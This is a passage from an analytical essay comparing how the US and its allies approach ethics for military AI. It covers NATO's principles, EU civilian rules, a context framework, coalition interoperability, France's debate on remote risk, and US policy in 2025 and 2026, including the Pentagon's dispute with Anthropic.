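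These problems come from comparing documents with different purposes. The French text was a ministry strategy, while the others were a workshop report, a beginner's guide, a framework for human enhancement and a list of risks. The agreement on law and human responsibility is still convincing because it appears in documents with little else in common. The evidence on bias and traceability is much weaker.

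Four years later, Liivoja had firmer material and could compare official principles. The American, British and NATO lists were easy to compare because their aims and scope are so similar. But Liivoja also finds that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" raise as many questions as they answer, and that none of the seven sets of principles compared defines accountability or responsibility. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argue that missing definitions and poor data now hinder the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. Allies could easily misread the French term "controlled AI", for example.

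Most of the differences Stanley-Lockman identifies fall outside the five principles. France made sovereignty part of its ethical framework, Australia listed sovereign capability as a topic under trust, and the Dutch researchers worried about dependence on foreign technology companies. Only Australia proposed a formal way to challenge a military system. Countries also differed in how far they applied civilian rules to their armed forces.

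### The role of EU civilian rules

EU data protection law exempts defense, but some member states apply it to their armed forces anyway. The EU also had guidelines for trustworthy civilian AI, and the German engineers used the accompanying checklist because no military equivalent existed. They found most of its questions useful. Stanley-Lockman reviewed the guidelines herself and found that the parts on audits, data quality and documentation suit armed forces well. The guidelines also require that AI never deceive people or do harm, which does not suit armed forces because they plan surprise attacks and use force deliberately.

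The AI Act of 2024 does not apply to military, defense and national security uses. The French ethics committee's *Avis* approved of this exclusion but warned of two indirect dangers from civilian rules. Heavy regulation might weaken European companies until French forces had to depend on "other people's AI". Rules on civilian software for personnel, finance and logistics might also slow down operations that need the same data. German engineers had welcomed civilian rules as guidance, while the French committee saw them as a possible threat to sovereignty, so European allies may differ as much with each other on civilian rules as they do with the United States.

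### NATO's principles and the slower work of applying them

Stanley-Lockman expected NATO to issue principles that would give smaller allies something to follow. She was right, and did not have to wait long. In October 2021, two months after her report, NATO published six:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- bias mitigation

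Five of NATO's six principles correspond to DOD's, partly in the same words, and the new one is lawfulness. The United States now shares a common text with five of the six allies in the ethics report. The exception is Australia, which is not a NATO member. NATO members reached agreement partly by leaving out difficult subjects, such as sovereignty over algorithms and a right to challenge a system. Members that already had national principles could keep them.

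In 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert. According to NATO, the board's main task is to turn the principles into practical toolkits and a certification standard. The standard is meant to cover the process of building and managing AI, so it would not specify how accurate a classifier must be. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, and the people running their AI projects must regularly assess themselves against the principles. The toolkits are voluntary for national armed forces, which own most of the alliance's military systems.

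NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 kept the six principles and added coverage of generative AI. It also set goals to develop more standards and assessment templates and to build a testing network across the alliance. NATO acknowledged that it still needed to know more about which laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies were available. Stanley-Lockman sees standards as NATO's particular strength, but the alliance has moved much more slowly on them than on principles.

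Only some of her other expectations have come true. Britain published the ethical approach she anticipated. She also hoped that allies would stop treating military AI and autonomous weapons as one subject, and the French committee now insists on the distinction. However, contestability has not entered NATO's principles, and French concern about sovereignty has grown.

### Judging responsibility by context

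A principle such as explainability can require different things of different systems. To sort these cases, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, offer the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization framework, which classifies military uses of AI by domain, type of operation and level of conflict. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Operations are offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or service and support. The levels of conflict are peace, the "grey zone" of hostile acts short of war, and high-intensity warfare. Five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict give 75 contexts, and users can combine several for a mission that does not fit into one.

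Meerveld and Lindelauf show what this means for transparency. A mine-hunting underwater drone works with noisy sonar data and may have to decide within moments. Its operators need a confidence level they can read at once, and a fail-safe in case the drone is wrong. Satellite operators avoiding a collision usually have hours or days, so they can examine the calculations in detail before they move the satellite and audit them afterwards.

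Accountability changes in a similar way. If a software agent defends an electrical grid against hackers, no human can approve each of its actions in time. People must exercise their responsibility beforehand, by testing the agent and limiting what it may do, and they must be able to trace its actions afterward. During a grey zone conflict, they must also ensure its response does not cut off civilians' power or escalate the dispute.

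The framework would help allies notice when they are discussing different situations, but it does not specify how much explanation or testing is enough. Two countries could place a system in the same context and still set different thresholds. The three features also leave out the time available for a decision and the damage an error would do, although Meerveld and Lindelauf use both to explain why the sea differs from space. France's 2019 method addresses the damage directly by scaling tests to how critical a function is. Allies could use the framework and the French method together, agreeing first on the context and then on how serious a failure would be, and record both in something like Australia's risk matrix.

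## Whether ethical differences endanger coalitions

The allies' frameworks mostly agree, but Stanley-Lockman believes that the remaining differences could still damage joint operations. Her argument connects the two reports, because the channels in the Toolbox are of little use to governments that will not operate alongside each other. It has five steps:

1. Allies adopt different ethical rules for military AI.
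2. They build those rules into their systems, their legal authorizations and their rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force).
3. In a joint operation, partners cannot use each other's systems, or some of them bear more of the danger than others.
4. Governments trust each other less, and the coalition becomes less effective.
5. The United States can prevent this by leading its allies toward common views.

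She has little direct evidence for the middle steps. Her sources are a 2018 speech in which the NATO commander Denis Mercier warned that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together", a think tank commentary, a RAND study and a podcast. She cites only the podcast when she calls the damage inevitable. In it, Yll Bajraktari, executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, said that interoperability would suffer if allies joined a ban on autonomous weapons and the United States did not. His warning about a binding ban on a type of weapon is plausible, but it does not show that differences over analysis or logistics software would do the same harm, and she leaves out autonomous weapons.

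### From principles to orders

Broad principles rarely conflict, because they require so little in any particular case. Suppose two allies promise "appropriate" human judgment. One lets an operator approve a list of ten targets at once, and the other requires the operator to examine each target separately. The two governments could sign the same declaration and still be unable to share a targeting cell. In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), Hill, who had just left the post of NATO legal adviser, observed that allies used similar terms in their national strategies but might not agree on how to apply them to a specific system.

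This weakens the first step of the argument without making coalitions any safer. Whether allies use the same wording is poor evidence of whether they will have a dispute later. Stanley-Lockman partly accepts this, writing that implementation depends less on principles or tools than on the bodies that oversee them, and that in 2021 it was too early to compare those bodies. Her example of Australia's assurance plans shows how an ethical concern can become a contract requirement, but she gives no similar example of an AI principle changing an ally's rules of engagement.

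Even when the rules differ, coalitions have ways to cope. Hill cites Peter Olson, who describes NATO as expecting each country to act lawfully under the legal framework that applies to it, without requiring a common body of law. Governments also place "national caveats" on their troops, limiting where they may go or what they may do.

Canada joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, but the United States did not. The treaty allows its members to take part in operations with countries outside it. According to The Monitor, which tracks how countries carry out the ban, Canada set out its position on such operations in its implementing law and policy statements. In 2012 Canadian officials said they had gone further than the law by prohibiting other activities as a matter of policy. They planned to put these limits into operational directives that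 would bind soldiers under military justice. The arrangement drew political criticism from people who thought the law's exceptions were too generous, but the two countries' forces kept working together.

AI may be harder to separate from the rest of an operation than a cluster bomb, which a Canadian crew can refuse to load. If an American model has already ranked the targets on a shared list, Canadian officers may not know which of their decisions it has influenced. A caveat against using that model would work only if the coalition kept records of where the model's output went, so traceability matters more for this purpose than identical principles.

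### The French debate on remote risk

The most distinctive difference the ethics report describes concerns danger to soldiers. In its 1999 doctrine on the military profession, the French army wrote that the state gives a soldier the responsibility to inflict death and destruction "at the risk of his life". French officers have since asked whether someone who operates a weapon from far away meets that condition, and whether killing is still legitimate if only one side faces danger.

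One French army colonel argued that soldiers must remain at the heart of a conflict, at the risk of their lives if necessary. The colonel believed this preserves moral and political legitimacy, which makes up for the loss in tactical effectiveness. The French defense ethics committee warned in 2021 that operators of highly autonomous weapons may feel less involved in the decision to fire and become detached. Officers also wanted guidance for hostile acts short of war, where the usual rules of engagement often do not apply.

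Stanley-Lockman acknowledges a strong argument on the other side, that a commander who could protect soldiers and chooses not to may be acting unethically. France had also been flying armed drones in the Sahel since December 2019, so its forces were using remote weapons despite the debate.

She thinks the debate could affect coalitions if technologically advanced allies send more AI-enabled support and fewer troops. Partners with soldiers on the ground might then conclude that those allies are unwilling to share the risk to life. For this she cites RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues that included a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. Its main findings give her mixed support. One insight from the game was that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones "may not be seen as a reduced security commitment". But Wong and colleagues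 also concluded that such systems could affect the United States' ability to assure its allies of its commitment. A wargame shows how a group of players reacted to one scenario, so it can't establish how a parliament would react to real casualties.

The resentment would not require an ethical disagreement either. If two allies held the same view of remote warfare but only one could afford drones, the other would still suffer most of the losses.

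### Money, data and speed

The spending gap that Stanley-Lockman stresses in the Toolbox may harm coalitions more than differences in ethics. Canada could deal with a legal difference by issuing directives, but directives can't supply weapons that an ally lacks. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erik Lin-Greenberg, then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. Many members had few precision-guided weapons and often lacked the training to use them, so a few allies had to carry out most of the air campaign. AI could divide an alliance in the same way into "haves" and "have-nots".

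However, unresolved ethical questions can widen the gap by delaying spending, since many allies want an approach to ethical risk before they invest. Stanley-Lockman also warns that a government might be tempted to treat work on ethics as its whole contribution and so "do" AI "on the cheap". Even with excellent principles, such an ally could have nothing to contribute to an operation.

Lin-Greenberg examines the same coalitions and finds several other sources of strain. Allies often share finished reports instead of raw intelligence, which can reveal how good a country's sensors are. These reports are much less useful for training a model. Allies may also distrust each other's intentions. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence shared for operations against the Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Enemies could damage models the whole coalition uses by corrupting the data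 of the ally with the weakest security. They could also fake a commander's voice to issue false orders, or fake a leader's speech to make allies doubt each other.

Speed creates a different problem, because allies need time to bargain. In a US exercise, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship and the network automatically sent another system to collect more information. An AI program then chose the best available platform to attack the ship and passed the targeting data to a destroyer. Several governments would struggle to agree on a strike in the time such a system leaves them. Hill adds that some NATO members might see faster action as a way around the alliance's political control and consensus rule.

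NATO has faced a similar problem before. Until 1978, analysts believed that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO leaders a week to decide on a response. Soviet bloc modernization then cut the preparation time to 14 days and the decision time to four. NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improved its communications and held more exercises. Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies could again delegate some decisions in advance, but acknowledges that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments do not want. AI can shorten decision time far more than Soviet bloc modernization did, so the precedent supports planning ahead but doesn't show that delegation will be enough.

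Most of these problems would exist even if all allies had the same ethical rules. Ethics has more effect on trust in AI, which differs between countries. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of people in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. The survey covered the general public, and officers who have trained with a system may think differently. A commander may also reject a recommendation because nobody can explain it, without any disagreement over values.

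Lin-Greenberg proposes mostly practical remedies. Allies could agree on which operations they are willing to use AI for, starting with those outside combat, and add AI to their wargames. They could set common data formats and, as Stanley-Lockman also suggests, use cryptography to protect the data they share. NATO's experience in Afghanistan shows that such measures can work. More than three dozen countries had troops there, and at first their computer networks generally could not communicate. NATO drafted agreements on sharing intelligence and built a common network. It did this without its members first having to settle their wider political differences, although exchanging battlefield information is much simpler than sharing an AI model.

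Stanley-Lockman similarly proposes that the Five Eyes countries add ethical risk assessments to joint exercises. These assessments would also be a good test of her argument, since officers would learn which national rules actually stop them from using a partner's system. Neither she nor Lin-Greenberg identifies an operation that failed because coalition members had different ethical rules for AI.

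### The missing weapons

Such a failure is easiest to imagine with autonomous weapons. When the ethics report came out, Germany's governing parties had written support for a ban into their coalition agreement, while the United States opposed one. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72 percent of people in Germany and 74 percent in South Korea opposed the use of these weapons, compared with 52 percent in the United States. Germany and South Korea both host large American forces. In a war, either government might refuse to let the United States use such weapons from its territory, and a common data format would not solve that problem.

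Stanley-Lockman leaves these weapons out, which makes the allies look more united than they were. Separating the subjects may help allies make progress on less controversial systems, but her finding of few differences cannot show how much military AI as a whole endangers coalitions.

The separation has also become harder to maintain in US policy. In January 2023, DOD revised its directive on autonomy in weapons and required AI in those weapons to follow the department's five ethical principles. The main US diplomatic text on the subject, issued the following month, covers both AI and autonomy.

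### Whether the United States can lead

For a time, events supported the idea of American leadership. In June 2022, DOD published its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which gave offices specific tasks under the six tenets Hicks had set and included work with allies on common norms. In February 2023, the United States released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contained voluntary commitments on matters such as legal compliance, testing, bias and the ability to switch systems off. China answered with its Global AI Initiative in October, according to Lawfare, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced multilateral work on the American declaration in November. Supporting states met the following March.

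All six allies in the ethics report endorsed the declaration. This is the best evidence for the last step of her argument, because its commitments closely resemble DOD's principles. But it is evidence only of agreement on general language, since a government can endorse the declaration without changing any of its rules of engagement.

Allies were also leading efforts of their own. The United States supported the outcomes of the Dutch and South Korean summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands did so, but the United States and China did not.

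In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, cut by about half. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, he prioritized speed and treated delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment of the models. He also called for models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. Stanley-Lockman had assumed that the United States would be ahead on responsible AI and would help its allies catch up. Five years later, the greater risk of divergence came from Washington. Her concern about differences has become more relevant, but her remedy is less convincing because it relied on American leadership.

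The policy on supplier restrictions led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

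The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came too late for Stanley-Lockman to discuss, but it can be compared with France's "controlled AI". Like the French ministry, the Pentagon worried about a supplier's control over a model, though this supplier was from its own country. The dispute began over limits on use, whereas the French concern was national sovereignty. An ally that buys an American model could face both problems at once, because the supplier and the US government might each want a say in how the ally's forces use it.

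Allies can still agree on narrower matters even if the United States does not lead on principles. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country owns it. Allies would also agree in advance how to report, review and, where necessary, reverse what their autonomous systems do. Alliance staffs already negotiate such questions informally and under time pressure. The shared procedure would let a partner intervene when a system broke its rules, though it would not resolve the French debate on risk or the German objection to autonomous weapons.
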